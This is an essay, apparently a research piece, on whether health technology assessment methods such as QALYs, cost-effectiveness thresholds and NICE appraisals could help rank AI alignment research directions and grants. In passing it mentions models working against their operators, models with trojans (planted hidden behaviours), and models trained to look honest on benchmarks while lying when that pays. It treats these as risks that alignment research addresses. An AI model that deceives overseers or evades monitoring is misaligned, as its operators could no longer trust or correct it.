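# Could health technology assessment methods help prioritize alignment research directions?

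## What does health technology assessment do, and what must alignment funders decide?

Health technology assessment (HTA) is the formal evaluation of treatments, tests and programmes to decide whether a health system should pay for them. Analysts estimate how much health a new treatment adds, how much more it costs than the care patients already get, and whether the same money would do more good elsewhere. In England, a public body called the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) does this work, and its committees decide which treatments the National Health Service (NHS) must fund.

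AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems behave as people intend. Their funders also turn down good proposals, but have no comparable procedure for choosing. Whether they could borrow health technology assessment depends on how it works, which is easiest to see by following a single drug through it.

### An appraisal, step by step

Semaglutide is a weekly injection best known as the weight-loss drug Wegovy. In May 2026 NICE decided whether the NHS should also pay for it to prevent heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths in adults with existing cardiovascular disease and a body mass index (BMI) of at least 27. NICE's *Semaglutide for reducing the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events* (2026) gives the reasoning.

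An appraisal starts from the comparator, which is the care patients would otherwise receive. Here that was standard care, which meant lifestyle advice plus medicines such as cholesterol-lowering and antiplatelet drugs. The choice matters because every later number is a difference from the comparator, and it can be contentious. When NICE appraised tirzepatide, a rival drug, for obesity, the candidate comparators included two other drugs as well as diet and exercise support. According to NICE's *Committee discussion*, the committee chose diet and exercise support in primary care as the main comparator. It dropped one of the drugs, liraglutide, after clinicians and patients explained why most people would prefer semaglutide.

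The evidence on semaglutide came mainly from SELECT, a trial that randomly assigned 17,604 people to the drug or a placebo, on top of standard care. People on semaglutide had a first heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death at 0.80 times the rate of the placebo group (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.90). The trial excluded people with diabetes and people who had had a heart attack or stroke in the previous 60 days. NICE had to judge whether the result would also apply to these groups, and concluded that it probably would.

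SELECT did not follow patients for the rest of their lives, so Novo Nordisk, the manufacturer, built a model to estimate what would happen in the remaining years. Simulated patients begin with established cardiovascular disease and move between health states: a heart attack, a stroke, the period after one event, the period after two different events, and death. The company calculated the chance of a first event from curves it fitted to the trial data. An external assessment group reviewed the model for NICE and disagreed with parts of it, most of all with how it treated the years after the trial. Novo Nordisk assumed that anyone who stops the injections loses all further benefit, and raised their risk accordingly. The reviewers replied that some people had stopped during the trial, so the curves already reflected this and needed no further adjustment.

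### From QALYs to a decision

A model of this kind yields a cost and a quantity of health for each option. The unit of health is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life weighted by health-related quality, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. NICE (2022), in a methods manual last updated in March 2026, wants patients to report their own health, preferably on a standard questionnaire called the EQ-5D. A representative sample of the UK public supplies the weights by choosing between health states. The analyst multiplies the time spent in each state by its weight and adds up the results.

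Suppose a treatment lets someone spend five years at quality 0.7 instead of 0.6, and costs £12,000 more than the comparator. The gain is 5 × (0.7 − 0.6) = 0.5 QALYs. The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) is the extra cost divided by the extra benefit:

ICER = £12,000 / 0.5 = £24,000 per QALY

To turn this into a decision, somebody has to name a threshold, the most they will pay for one more QALY. Net benefit is then the benefit multiplied by the threshold, minus the cost:

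At £20,000 per QALY: (0.5 × £20,000) − £12,000 = −£2,000

At £25,000 per QALY: (0.5 × £25,000) − £12,000 = +£500

The treatment is the same in both lines. Only the threshold has moved, and the answer has gone from no to yes.

The same result can be expressed in units of health. If the NHS can buy a QALY elsewhere for £20,000, then £12,000 would have bought other patients 0.6 QALYs. Spending it here buys only 0.5, so the population loses 0.1 QALYs overall. *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment* points out that this calculation is mathematically equivalent to comparing an ICER with a threshold. However, the ICER makes it easier to forget the other patients.

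The example also leaves out discounting. NICE discounts future costs and future health at 3.5% a year. If the whole cost falls at the start and each year's gain counts from the beginning of that year, discounting reduces the 0.5 QALYs to about 0.47 and raises the ICER to about £25,700. That is above a threshold of £25,000, so the answer is again no.

In principle, the threshold should equal the health the NHS could have produced with the same money. NICE admits that it lacks the information to calculate this exactly, so it uses a range. The range has been £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY since a government decision took effect in 2026, up from £20,000 to £30,000 (NICE, 2025). If the ICER is below the range and the committee believes the estimate, it will normally recommend the technology. The higher the ICER, the stronger the case the committee wants on other grounds, such as benefits that the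 QALY misses.

Semaglutide was an easy case because both estimates of its ICER fell well below even £20,000. Novo Nordisk's assumptions about the years after the trial gave £14,594, and the reviewers' gave £6,878. NICE did not settle which was right. If a QALY elsewhere costs £25,000, then even at the higher estimate, other patients lose only about 0.58 QALYs for each one semaglutide produces. NICE recommended the drug at a confidential discount, and the NHS in England had 90 days to start funding it.

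Tirzepatide was harder because the committee did not know how long the benefits would last, and so many people might qualify that a mistake would be expensive. It therefore refused to go above £20,000 per QALY, then the bottom of the range. The manufacturer had asked for access for people with a BMI of 30 or more and a weight-related illness, but NICE raised the BMI requirement to 35.

Nobody in either appraisal ranked the drug against other treatments, such as one for cancer. NICE compares each treatment separately with the threshold, which stands in for everything else the NHS could buy. It recommends 91% of the treatments it evaluates, around 70 a year. Routine HTA therefore produces a series of yes-or-no answers rather than the league table some people hope it would give alignment funders.

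### Paying for a treatment and paying for a study

Health systems must also decide whether to pay for more evidence. NICE's committees face this decision whenever a treatment looks promising but the evidence for it is limited. For medicines, they can recommend managed access, which gives patients the drug for a limited period, paid for by a dedicated fund, while data are collected. NICE reserves this for uncertainty that new evidence could feasibly resolve within five years. A committee can also conclude that a treatment needs more research before the NHS funds it. It is supposed to consider first how valuable the extra evidence would be to the NHS, whether anyone is likely to carry out the study, and how long the findings would take.

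A treatment is worth adopting if it produces more health than the same money would produce elsewhere. Research needs a different test because a study produces no health directly, leaving aside its participants. A study is worth funding if its findings might change what somebody does, and if that change would be worth more than the study costs.

Semaglutide shows that uncertainty alone does not make research valuable. NICE's team said that better trial evidence on how stopping treatment relates to later heart attacks and diabetes would have been helpful. The two ICERs differ by a factor of two because they treat this relationship differently. But NICE would have recommended the drug either way, so a study to settle the question would have been worth very little for this decision. With tirzepatide, where the ICERs were close to the limit, a study of long-term effects could have changed who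 got the drug.

Ranking alignment research resembles the decision to fund a study. A grant to study the internal workings of a language model does not immediately make any deployed system safer. The benefit comes later, if a developer trains a model differently or a regulator holds one back because of the results. The parallel is loose in one respect, because a clinical trial tests an existing treatment, while much alignment research tries to invent one. That is closer to drug discovery, which happens years before NICE gets involved.

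### Alignment research and who pays for it

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI and funds research on it, divides the problem into two questions in *Our priority research areas*: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. Researchers have split these questions into directions, or agendas, which a funder can support separately.

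Interpretability researchers study a neural network's internal computations to find out why it produces its outputs. Scalable oversight researchers look for ways to supervise AI work that people cannot check unaided. One approach is to have a second AI system criticise the first, so that a human judge only has to weigh the criticism. AI control researchers assume that a model may be working against its operators, and design monitoring and restrictions that would hold anyway. Others build evaluations that measure what dangerous things a model can do and how inclined it is to do them. Mathematicians and computer scientists also look for theoretical guarantees that a system will meet its specification.

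These directions overlap and contribute to one another. For instance, a control scheme may depend on an interpretability tool as one of its monitors, which makes it hard to estimate the value of either alone.

The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until 2025), funded mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Not all of this is alignment research. *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page by the research training programme MATS, gives a narrower figure of over $150 million for the technical team's grants in 2025.

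*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post written by one of the funder's staff in spring 2026, describes three routes to a grant: proposals that arrive from outside, renewals for existing grantees, and new organisations that staff think should exist and for which they recruit a founder. In the comments, staff explained that a group can do useful work and still fall short of their "ROI bar on the current margin". This is in effect a threshold, though they gave no figure for it. According to the post, the scarce resource is the time of people who can investigate grants, and a new recruit would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year.

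Coefficient Giving makes grants quickly. A typical grant needs the active approval of one person besides its main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million, for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. By contrast, Novo Nordisk had to submit a trial, a model and a price before the NHS would pay for its semaglutide injection. Speed is valuable if Coefficient Giving's staff are right that very powerful AI may be only a few years off, so quick decisions don't show that it chooses badly. But an outsider cannot reconstruct why Resolution got $160 million and something else did not, whereas much of the reasoning about semaglutide is public, apart from the discounted price and some of the data.

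AISI runs something closer to a conventional research competition. *The Alignment Project* reports first-round awards of over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. AISI received more than 800 applications and scored each for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability. It shortlisted 101 and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. None of the five criteria is an estimate of benefit per pound. AISI now thinks it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

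AI companies employ their own alignment researchers, whose budgets are not included in the sums above, and also fund alignment research elsewhere. OpenAI put £5.6 million into the Alignment Project, whose other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the company, may give about $250 million in 2026, according to the August 2026 *AI safety funder bulletin*. That figure is a guess based on public statements, and it covers biosecurity and cybersecurity as well as model safety.

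Funders deciding what to support first can find plenty of lists of research priorities. For *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) drew on the published priorities of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and AISI, among others, and revised their draft with comments from more than 100 participants from 11 countries. They sorted the field into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment, and listed many topics under each heading, but did not rank the topics or estimate their costs. That is unsurprising in a document meant to record broad agreement, because researchers can agree that a dozen topics matter far more easily than they can agree on which to drop. A 2025 survey did ask experts to score individual directions.

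### What the method needs

NICE could reach an answer on semaglutide because several conditions held, and each is in some doubt for alignment.

1. There was a shared unit of benefit. A QALY from a heart drug counts the same as a QALY from a hip operation, apart from some specified exceptions. Interpretability and AI control have no common unit of output.
2. There was a known budget. NICE justifies cost-effectiveness analysis by the NHS's fixed budget, under which money for one treatment comes out of another. Coefficient Giving's spending on AI is set to almost triple in a year, and its staff say that they run short of investigators before they run short of money.
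3. There was a named decision-maker. A committee made the recommendation, and regulations oblige NHS bodies to follow it. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists eleven separate grantmakers, and none of them can oblige an AI company to use what the research finds.
4. There was a defined set of options. NICE fixes the treatment, the patients and the comparators in a scope before the analysis begins. Some of the options open to an alignment funder do not exist until the funder recruits somebody to start them.
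5. There were outcome data. The SELECT investigators could count heart attacks in two groups of almost 9,000 people. An alignment funder would like to count catastrophes that did not happen, and has no second world without the research to compare with this one.

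## Is there a unit that could do for alignment research what the QALY does for health?

The QALY lets NICE judge a heart drug and a hip operation by the same standard. People working on AI safety have proposed units that might let a funder do the same for interpretability and AI control, including one closely modelled on the QALY. So far, none of these units can rank research directions unless someone has already worked out most of the ranking. The difficulty lies in the weights, and the QALY's weights are a good place to start.

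### Where QALY weights come from

The EQ-5D questionnaire asks patients about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the current version, the EQ-5D-5L, each has five levels, from no problems to extreme problems. That makes 5⁵ = 3,125 possible health states, and each needs a numerical value so that QALYs can be calculated.

The weights come from interviews in which members of the public give up hypothetical years of life. *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L, a Generic Measure of Health-Related Quality of Life* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2023) describes the method for the UK, and the same team's *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026) gives the resulting weights. The team interviewed 1,200 adults, who each valued ten health states.

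In the time trade-off method, an interviewer asks a respondent to compare ten years in some state of ill health with a shorter life in full health, and changes the length of the shorter life until the respondent finds the two equally good. A respondent who finds seven healthy years as good as ten ill ones has given the state a weight of 7/10 = 0.7.

Respondents consider some health states worse than being dead. For these states, the interviewer adds ten healthy years before the ten ill ones. If a respondent would accept as few as five healthy years in place of all twenty, the state's weight is (5 − 10)/10 = −0.5. The worst state in the UK results, with the most severe problems on all five dimensions, has a weight of −0.567.

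The interviews covered only 102 of the 3,125 states, and the weights for the rest were estimated with a statistical model. NICE's previous weights dated from the early 1990s. NICE confirmed on August 27, 2026 that it would adopt the new weights, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, by the pharmaceutical industry association ABPI.

Before that, NICE had commissioned a recalculation of 39 past decisions using the new weights, which changed only the value placed on the health the drugs produced. The ICERs of cancer medicines fell by a median of 12%. For non-cancer medicines that did not extend life, ICERs rose by a median of 59%, although this figure is based on only 11 ICERs.

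### What the QALY assumes, and who objects

Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, explain when it makes sense to multiply time by a weight. The weight of a health state must not depend on how long someone spends in it, so a person who would give up three years out of ten to be healthy must also be willing to give up six out of twenty. People must also be neutral about risk, so that one extra year for certain is as good as a 50% chance of two. Studies of choices between such gambles consistently find that people are not risk-neutral.

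Adding QALYs across people requires the further assumption that a QALY counts the same whoever gains it and however many people share it. Health economists summarise this as "a QALY is a QALY is a QALY". Under this assumption, ten people gaining 0.1 QALYs each count the same as one person gaining a whole QALY.

The fiercest objection concerns disability. Nielsen (2025), in *Cost-Effectiveness and the Distinction Between Quantitative and Qualitative Disability Discrimination*, imagines a health system that can treat only one of two groups of ten patients. Group A includes one disabled person and group B includes five. Treatment adds 20 years of life for a patient without a disability and 15 for a patient with one, whose years have a weight of 0.8:

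Group A: (9 × 20 × 1) + (1 × 15 × 0.8) = 192 QALYs

Group B: (5 × 20 × 1) + (5 × 15 × 0.8) = 160 QALYs

If a health system that maximises QALYs has to choose between two otherwise similar groups, it will treat the one with fewer disabled members. The US National Council on Disability, a federal agency, calls decisions of this kind discriminatory in *Quality-Adjusted Life Years and the Devaluation of Life with Disability*, and wants insurers and government to reject the QALY. Congress has imposed a narrower restriction through the Inflation Reduction Act, which forbids Medicare, when it negotiates drug prices, from treating an extension of life as less valuable because the patient is elderly, disabled or terminally ill.

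The philosopher Greg Bognar replies that such examples show only how a health system could discriminate. In practice, agencies use averages over large groups, compare treatments for the same condition, and then fund the treatment for everyone who qualifies. Nielsen accepts much of this but answers that the principle itself still discriminates and can do so indirectly in practice, for example if drugs for conditions common among disabled people get lower priority. Nielsen also thinks that counting a shorter lifespan is easier to justify than giving a disabled person's life a lower quality weight. In the example, the groups differ by 32 QALYs, of which 20 come from lifespan and 12 from the quality weight.

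Removing the quality weight from the QALY also causes problems. One proposed replacement, equal value of life-years gained, counts every added year of life as a full year, whatever the patient's health. Lakdawalla and Doctor (2024) show in *A principled approach to non-discrimination in cost-effectiveness* that this measure can give inconsistent answers when standard care changes, and that a tiny change in survival can produce a huge change in value. They prefer a method that adjusts for risk and existing disability, though it too avoids discrimination only under certain conditions.

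Others object that the QALY ignores how health is distributed. *Eliciting Distributive Preferences in Health Care Resource Allocation* describes the complaint that large gains for a few people count the same as small gains for many. NICE makes one exception, multiplying QALYs by 1.2 or 1.7 when a condition is severe enough. People also disagree about whose preferences should count. People who become paraplegic often adapt in ways that outsiders do not expect, so patients and the public may value the same condition differently. A common compromise, which NICE uses, is for patients to describe their health and for the public to value the states they describe.

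*Quality-Adjusted Life Years, Quality-Adjusted Life-Year-Like Measures, or Neither* points out that the QALY is more than 50 years old and that few of the arguments for or against it are new. Most are about what a health system ought to value. A government can settle such disagreements, however imperfectly, with a survey or a law, and analysts can then do the calculations.

### A year of research as the unit

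The nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) commissioned models in 2023 to compare programmes that draw people into safety research. The models measure benefit in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year's work, starting now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The work is on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop deliberately misleading inputs from fooling an AI system. Work that differs from this standard gets a higher or lower weight.

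| Component | What it adjusts for | Values in the models |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Hours of research | 1 = 40 hours a week for 50 weeks |
| Scientist-equivalence | Type of researcher | Scientist 1, professor 10, engineer 0.1, PhD student 0.1 |
| Ability | Skill relative to the machine learning average | About 0.9 to 1.5 for students, 1 for professionals, 10 for a hand-picked researcher |
| Relevance | Value of the topic relative to adversarial robustness | 0 to 100 |
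| Productivity | Output relative to the researcher's peak | About 0.5 midway through a PhD |
| Time discount | How soon the research happens | 20% less for each year of delay |
| Staying in AI | Chance that the researcher has not left the field | Falls over a career |

The model multiplies these together and adds up the result over 60 years:

QARYs per participant = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

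A programme's benefit is the total with it minus the total without it, much as a QALY gain is the difference in QALYs between a treatment and its comparator.

Suppose a funder spends $500,000 to move a scientist for one year onto trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model. The scientist would otherwise have worked on something with a relevance of 0. The modellers rated the scientist's ability at 10 and the relevance of trojans at 10, so the year starts out worth 1 × 10 × 10 = 100 QARYs. Discounting and slightly less than peak productivity reduce this to 84, or about 170 per $1 million.

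The modellers compared that benchmark with real and hypothetical programmes:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship (high-school students) | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge (a prize) | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
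| Conference workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Hypothetical cheaper workshop | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |
| Hypothetical power-aversion prize | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |
| Conference social event | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The worst programme costs more than 6,000 times as much per QARY as the best. Some of that gap comes from what the models leave out. Atlas had broader aims than technical safety research, and its organisers were too busy to check the assumptions about it. A $5,200 social event also could not be scaled up to use $9 million.

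Readers who checked the numbers doubted some of them. The attendance figure for the social event included roughly anyone who stayed for more than five minutes, and one reader calculated that each attendee was supposed to produce about half a QARY as a result of going. The same reader noticed that the code divided by 400 attendees in one place, although the model produced an average of about 312. Another reader could not find the ability weight of 10 in the parameter files, where every ability was set to 1.

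Readers also asked why a professor should count as much as ten scientists, and which inputs came from evidence and which from CAIS's own views. The modellers defended valuing a scientist at ten times a PhD student on the grounds that few students become scientists and that scientists have many more citations. They acknowledged that most of their assumptions were first guesses, and said they meant the models to support decisions rather than make them.

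### The ranking is already in the weights

Errors in code can be fixed, but the relevance weight is a more fundamental problem. For example, the power-aversion prize is an imaginary competition that resembles the Trojan Detection Challenge, but costs $15,000 less and asks entrants to work on stopping AI systems from seeking power. It scores 25 times as many QARYs per dollar as the real challenge.

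Almost all of that lead comes from one number. The modellers gave trojans a relevance of 10 and power aversion a relevance of 100. They assumed that researchers entering the Trojan Detection Challenge already spent half their time on trojans and half on topics with a relevance of 0.1, for an average of 5.05. Afterwards, 2% of their work moves to the topic of the prize. If entrants to the power-aversion prize start from the same mix, the average relevance of their work becomes:

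Trojans: (0.98 × 5.05) + (0.02 × 10) = 5.15, a gain of 0.1

Power aversion: (0.98 × 5.05) + (0.02 × 100) = 6.95, a gain of 1.9

The second gain is 19 times the first, and the total benefits in the table differ by the same factor (490 QARYs against 26). The prize's lower cost accounts for the rest of the gap in QARYs per $1 million. If power aversion had the same relevance as trojans, the prize would score at most about 520 QARYs per $1 million instead of 9,900.

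This makes the QARY nearly circular as a way to rank research directions. Suppose a funder can pay the same scientist to spend the same year on either interpretability or AI control. Labour, ability, productivity and the discount are identical for both, so the ratio of QARYs is simply the ratio of the two relevance weights. The funder therefore has to rank the two directions already in order to set the weights.

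QALYs also need weights from outside, but those weights reflect preferences, such as a time trade-off respondent's willingness to give up three years to avoid ill health. CAIS defined relevance in a similar way, as the rate at which it would trade an hour of work on one topic for an hour on another. But somebody who gives trojans a relevance of 10 is predicting that this work will do ten times as much for safety as work on adversarial robustness. If that prediction is wrong, interviewing 1,200 people would not correct it.

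In the CAIS models, the topic weights reflect the organisation's worldview. The modellers acknowledged that a programme's estimated impact could differ by a factor of more than 1,000 between two plausible views about relevance. They proposed that future evaluators compare participants' research topics before and after a programme with those of a control group. That would be an improvement, but it would measure only how many people changed topic, not whether the new topic was worth more.

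QARYs are more useful for comparing options within one topic. The cheaper workshop in the table is the real one with $75,000 less in awards, and it produces 250 QARYs instead of 360. The first $35,000 therefore buys QARYs at a rate of about 7,000 per $1 million, while the last $75,000 buys 110 QARYs, or about 1,500 per $1 million. The comparison can still inform a funder if the relevance weight is wrong, because the same weight applies to both versions.

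Adding research years together is also a problem because research projects often change one another's value, while one patient's recovery rarely affects the value of another's. For example, a tenth team building the same monitoring tool adds less than the first did. The CAIS models leave out such interactions.

### How much is later research worth?

In the CAIS models, each year of delay makes research 20% less valuable. Over eight years, roughly the time from partway through an undergraduate degree to the end of a PhD, this compounds dramatically:

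1 / 0.8⁸ ≈ 6

So one research year now is worth about six research years eight years from now. By comparison, at NICE's discount rate of 3.5% a year, one QALY now is worth about 1.3 QALYs eight years from now.

The modellers reasoned that research fields often grow exponentially at first, so an early researcher can influence many later ones. They suggested that if interpretability had begun a year earlier, it might now have 20% more researchers. They considered even 30% plausible, and expecting very powerful AI sooner would raise the rate further.

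Others think that the most valuable safety work will need more advanced models to study. For someone who believes research becomes 20% *more* valuable each year, the calculation is:

1 / 1.2⁸ ≈ 0.23

A research year now is then worth less than a quarter of a research year eight years from now. The two views differ by a factor of about 26. Choosing between them doesn't change the ranking of the professional programmes, which all influence research at about the same time, but it can reverse a comparison between programmes for students and programmes for working researchers. Among research directions, a high discount rate favours work that can start on today's models over theory that may take a decade to mature.

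### Basis points and exchange rates

A funder could instead measure what it ultimately cares about, the probability of catastrophe, in basis points. A basis point is 0.01 percentage points, so research that reduces the probability from 10% to 9.9% removes ten basis points. Unlike the QARY, this unit also applies to the work of politicians and lobbyists, and the funder could set a price per basis point.

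The CAIS modellers chose not to measure research in basis points of risk reduction because they would have needed strong assumptions about how research improves safety. A common shortcut is to assume that every doubling of total research effort cuts the risk by a fixed proportion, such as 5%. A doubling would then remove 50 basis points if the risk is 10%, but only five if it is 1%. Nobody has measured the 5%, and it applies to the whole field, so it cannot be used to compare interpretability with control.

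An analyst ranking directions in basis points would have to estimate how likely each one is to succeed, whether developers would use the result, which failures it would prevent, and how likely those failures were without it. If two directions each reduce the same risk proportionally, the one with the larger reduction ranks higher whether the risk is 1% or 10%. But directions often target different failures, and then the ranking depends on how likely each failure is. AI control, for example, is most valuable if models work against their operators, so a funder who thinks this unlikely will rank it lower. With basis points, the analyst at least has to write such beliefs down, whereas a relevance weight combines them into one number.

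Asking people directly for exchange rates between goods avoids the causal model. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, an EA Forum post, reports how a blogger's readers with experience in AI alignment, especially grantmaking, would trade one good for another. The blogger kept 50 of the 61 responses and disqualified the rest, mostly for failing a comprehension question. The common unit was one extra technical alignment researcher graduating from a programme like MATS, and one of the goods compared with it was $1 million for a sensible grantmaker who shared the respondent's values. The median answers implied that a researcher was worth $125,000, though individual estimates varied widely.

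A common unit makes it easy to derive other equivalences, and some looked odd to readers. Improving US AI policy by five percentage points was valued the same as 13 technical academics, 32.5 good makers of explanatory videos, or about $8.1 million. One reader thought that price absurdly low, because the US government can make binding rules for the leading AI companies. Another replied that the best AI think tanks ask for $2 million to $5 million, so $8 million might buy such an improvement. A third said any clarification of "5%" would probably change their estimates wildly.

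The items being valued were loosely defined too. One commenter thought that two people who both fitted the survey's description of an exceptional researcher could differ in impact by a factor of 10,000. The same commenter reported that adding a place to a MATS cohort costs only $20,000 to $25,000. Expansion may be worse value than that figure suggests because, as another reader pointed out, the next person admitted is probably weaker than the average graduate, and somebody else has often paid for much of their earlier training.

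A reader who analysed the survey answers found that valuations of policy work tended to correlate with each other, as did valuations of outreach and of technical work. This is reassuring about the survey because respondents seem to have answered from fairly coherent views, but those views could still be wrong. Forecasters have applied a similar method to individual AI safety grants from 2018. An exchange rate between interpretability and AI control would be another relevance weight for ranking directions, though it would come from many people instead of one organisation.

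### Benchmarks and citations as surrogate endpoints

If opinions about final outcomes are so unreliable, a funder might prefer to measure something observable, such as scores on a safety benchmark or citations to published papers. Medical researchers call such a measure a surrogate endpoint. It stands in for an outcome that would take too long or cost too much to observe. The SELECT trial, for example, could have used weight loss as a surrogate endpoint for semaglutide's effect on the heart, but it measured that effect directly.

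A surrogate can mislead even when it correlates strongly with the outcome. Heart attack survivors who have many irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors in the 1980s prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, on patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already reduced. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

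A safety benchmark could fail in a similar way. A developer might train a model until it gives honest answers to the test questions, without making it honest when it has something to gain from lying. Scores may also rise just because newer models understand the questions better. Citations have a different weakness. They measure how much other researchers use a paper, even if those researchers use it to make AI systems more capable.

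Health economists can check a surrogate against trials that measured both it and the final outcome, but nobody can do this for catastrophes. Researchers can check the earlier links, for instance by testing whether models with better honesty scores also deceive users less often in deployment. A benchmark that passed such a test would deserve more weight in a funding decision, though the last step to catastrophic risk would still rest on argument. QARYs need the same kind of check, because a year of research is an input, and models that use QARYs are built on the assumption that more research makes AI safer.

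### When the benefit may be negative

That assumption could be false for some projects. Techniques that make a model follow instructions more reliably also make it easier to sell, and the revenue can pay for faster development of more dangerous systems. Some critics believe much past safety research did harm in this way. Others worry that work on today's models draws people away from more important long-term problems, or that exaggerated results make companies and governments complacent.

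Health economists routinely account for harm by subtracting a drug's side effects from its QALY gain, so a drug that does more harm than good has a negative one. In the CAIS examples, by contrast, the lowest relevance weight is 0, for topics that contribute almost nothing to safety. A weight could be negative in principle, but an analyst would have to decide how much damage a given acceleration of AI does and how much of it to attribute to a particular project.

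A small chance of harm does not by itself change the expected benefit much. If there is a 90% chance that doubling safety research cuts the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%, the expected reduction is still 8%. But the odds may be much closer for a particular kind of project. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, built a model in which a small project on AI misalignment has, by default, a 96.4% chance of making no difference. If it does make a difference, there is a 70% chance that the effect is good. The project therefore has about a 2.5% chance of helping and a 1.1% chance of doing harm, so its expected value depends heavily on how large the harm would be. Two funders could agree that an interpretability project will succeed and still disagree about whether to fund it, because one of them expects AI companies to use the results mainly to build better products.

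Negative values also make the usual cost-effectiveness ratio misleading. If two projects each do 10 QARYs of harm, and one costs $1 million and the other $2 million, they score −10 and −5 QARYs per $1 million. The more expensive project looks better even though it does the same harm. Net benefit, which is the dollar value of the QARYs minus the project's cost, ranks them correctly. At $10,000 per QARY, the projects come out at −$1.1 million and −$2.1 million. However, a funder has to decide what a QARY is worth to calculate net benefit.

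## Where would a cost-effectiveness threshold for alignment research come from?

A funder can base a cost-effectiveness threshold on the least cost-effective grant it already makes. Economists call this a supply-side threshold. In the CAIS benchmark, $500,000 bought 84 QARYs, or about $6,000 each. If that were a funder's least cost-effective grant, paying more than $6,000 per QARY for something new would be a mistake, because the money would have to come from grants that produce QARYs for less. A demand-side threshold is based on what the people who benefit would be willing to pay. The two approaches give roughly the same threshold for British health care, but for alignment research they can differ by a factor of thousands.

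### What the NHS gets for its money

Claxton, Martin, Soares and colleagues (2015) took a supply-side approach to estimating NICE's threshold. They defined it as the extra cost that makes the health system give up one QALY elsewhere. Nobody observes those lost QALYs directly. A hospital that has to pay for a new drug might leave a nursing post empty, and some patients might wait longer as a result, but no record would link their wait to the drug.

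The team therefore estimated the loss statistically. The NHS in England gave most of its money to 152 local bodies, whose accounts divided spending into 23 clinical areas. Zamora and Towse (2023), in *The cost-per-QALY threshold in England*, explain how the calculation works:

1. Estimate how much spending in each clinical area rises when a local body's total budget rises by 1%.
2. Estimate how much mortality falls when spending in that area rises by 1%. Sicker places get more money, which can make spending look useless or even harmful. To get around this, the team used socioeconomic variables that predict spending but should affect deaths only through it.
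3. Convert the reduction in mortality into QALYs, with an allowance for people whose health improves but who would not have died.
4. Extend the result to the 12 clinical areas without mortality data.
5. Divide the extra spending by the total QALYs gained.

For example, if an extra £1 billion produced 77,000 QALYs, each would cost about £13,000. The team's central estimate for 2007/08 was close to this, at £12,936 per QALY. They estimated an 89% probability that the true figure was below £20,000, which was then the bottom of NICE's threshold range.

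That 89% reflects only the statistical error in the link between spending and deaths. Zamora and Towse argue that the other steps matter at least as much. For instance, the team estimated the spending increase in each clinical area separately, then scaled up the increases because they did not add up to the whole budget increase. Without this adjustment, the threshold estimate is £18,317. The model also attributes each year's health gains to that year's spending, although treatment in one year can prevent deaths in later ones. Zamora and Towse find several plausible sets of assumptions that put the threshold between £20,000 and £30,000.

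Later studies by an overlapping group of researchers instead produced lower estimates, first £5,000–£15,000 and then £5,000–£10,000. The Department of Health and Social Care uses £15,000 in its impact assessments. So after a decade of work with national spending and mortality data, plausible estimates still differ by a factor of about six.

On the demand side, *The social value of a QALY* reports two attempts to estimate what a QALY is worth to the British public. One started from the value transport planners put on preventing a death and gave £10,000 to £70,000 per QALY. The other was a survey, and most ways of combining its answers gave £18,000 to £40,000. These ranges overlap with the supply-side estimates.

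### Raising the threshold in a trade deal

If the low estimates are right, NICE's range was too high even before both ends rose by £5,000 in April 2026. The UK government agreed to the increase in a deal with the United States, which promised not to put tariffs on British medicines for at least three years. The UK also promised to raise its spending on new medicines from 0.3% of GDP to 0.6% by 2036. NICE expects to approve three to five more medicines a year as a result.

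Suppose the NHS pays £30,000 per QALY for a new drug. If it could have bought a QALY elsewhere for £15,000, other patients lose two QALYs for each one the drug provides. The Nuffield Trust's *We need transparency about diverted NHS funds under US trade agreement* (2026) gives the same ratio, stating that new branded medicines produce half the health that the money would produce in services such as GP care.

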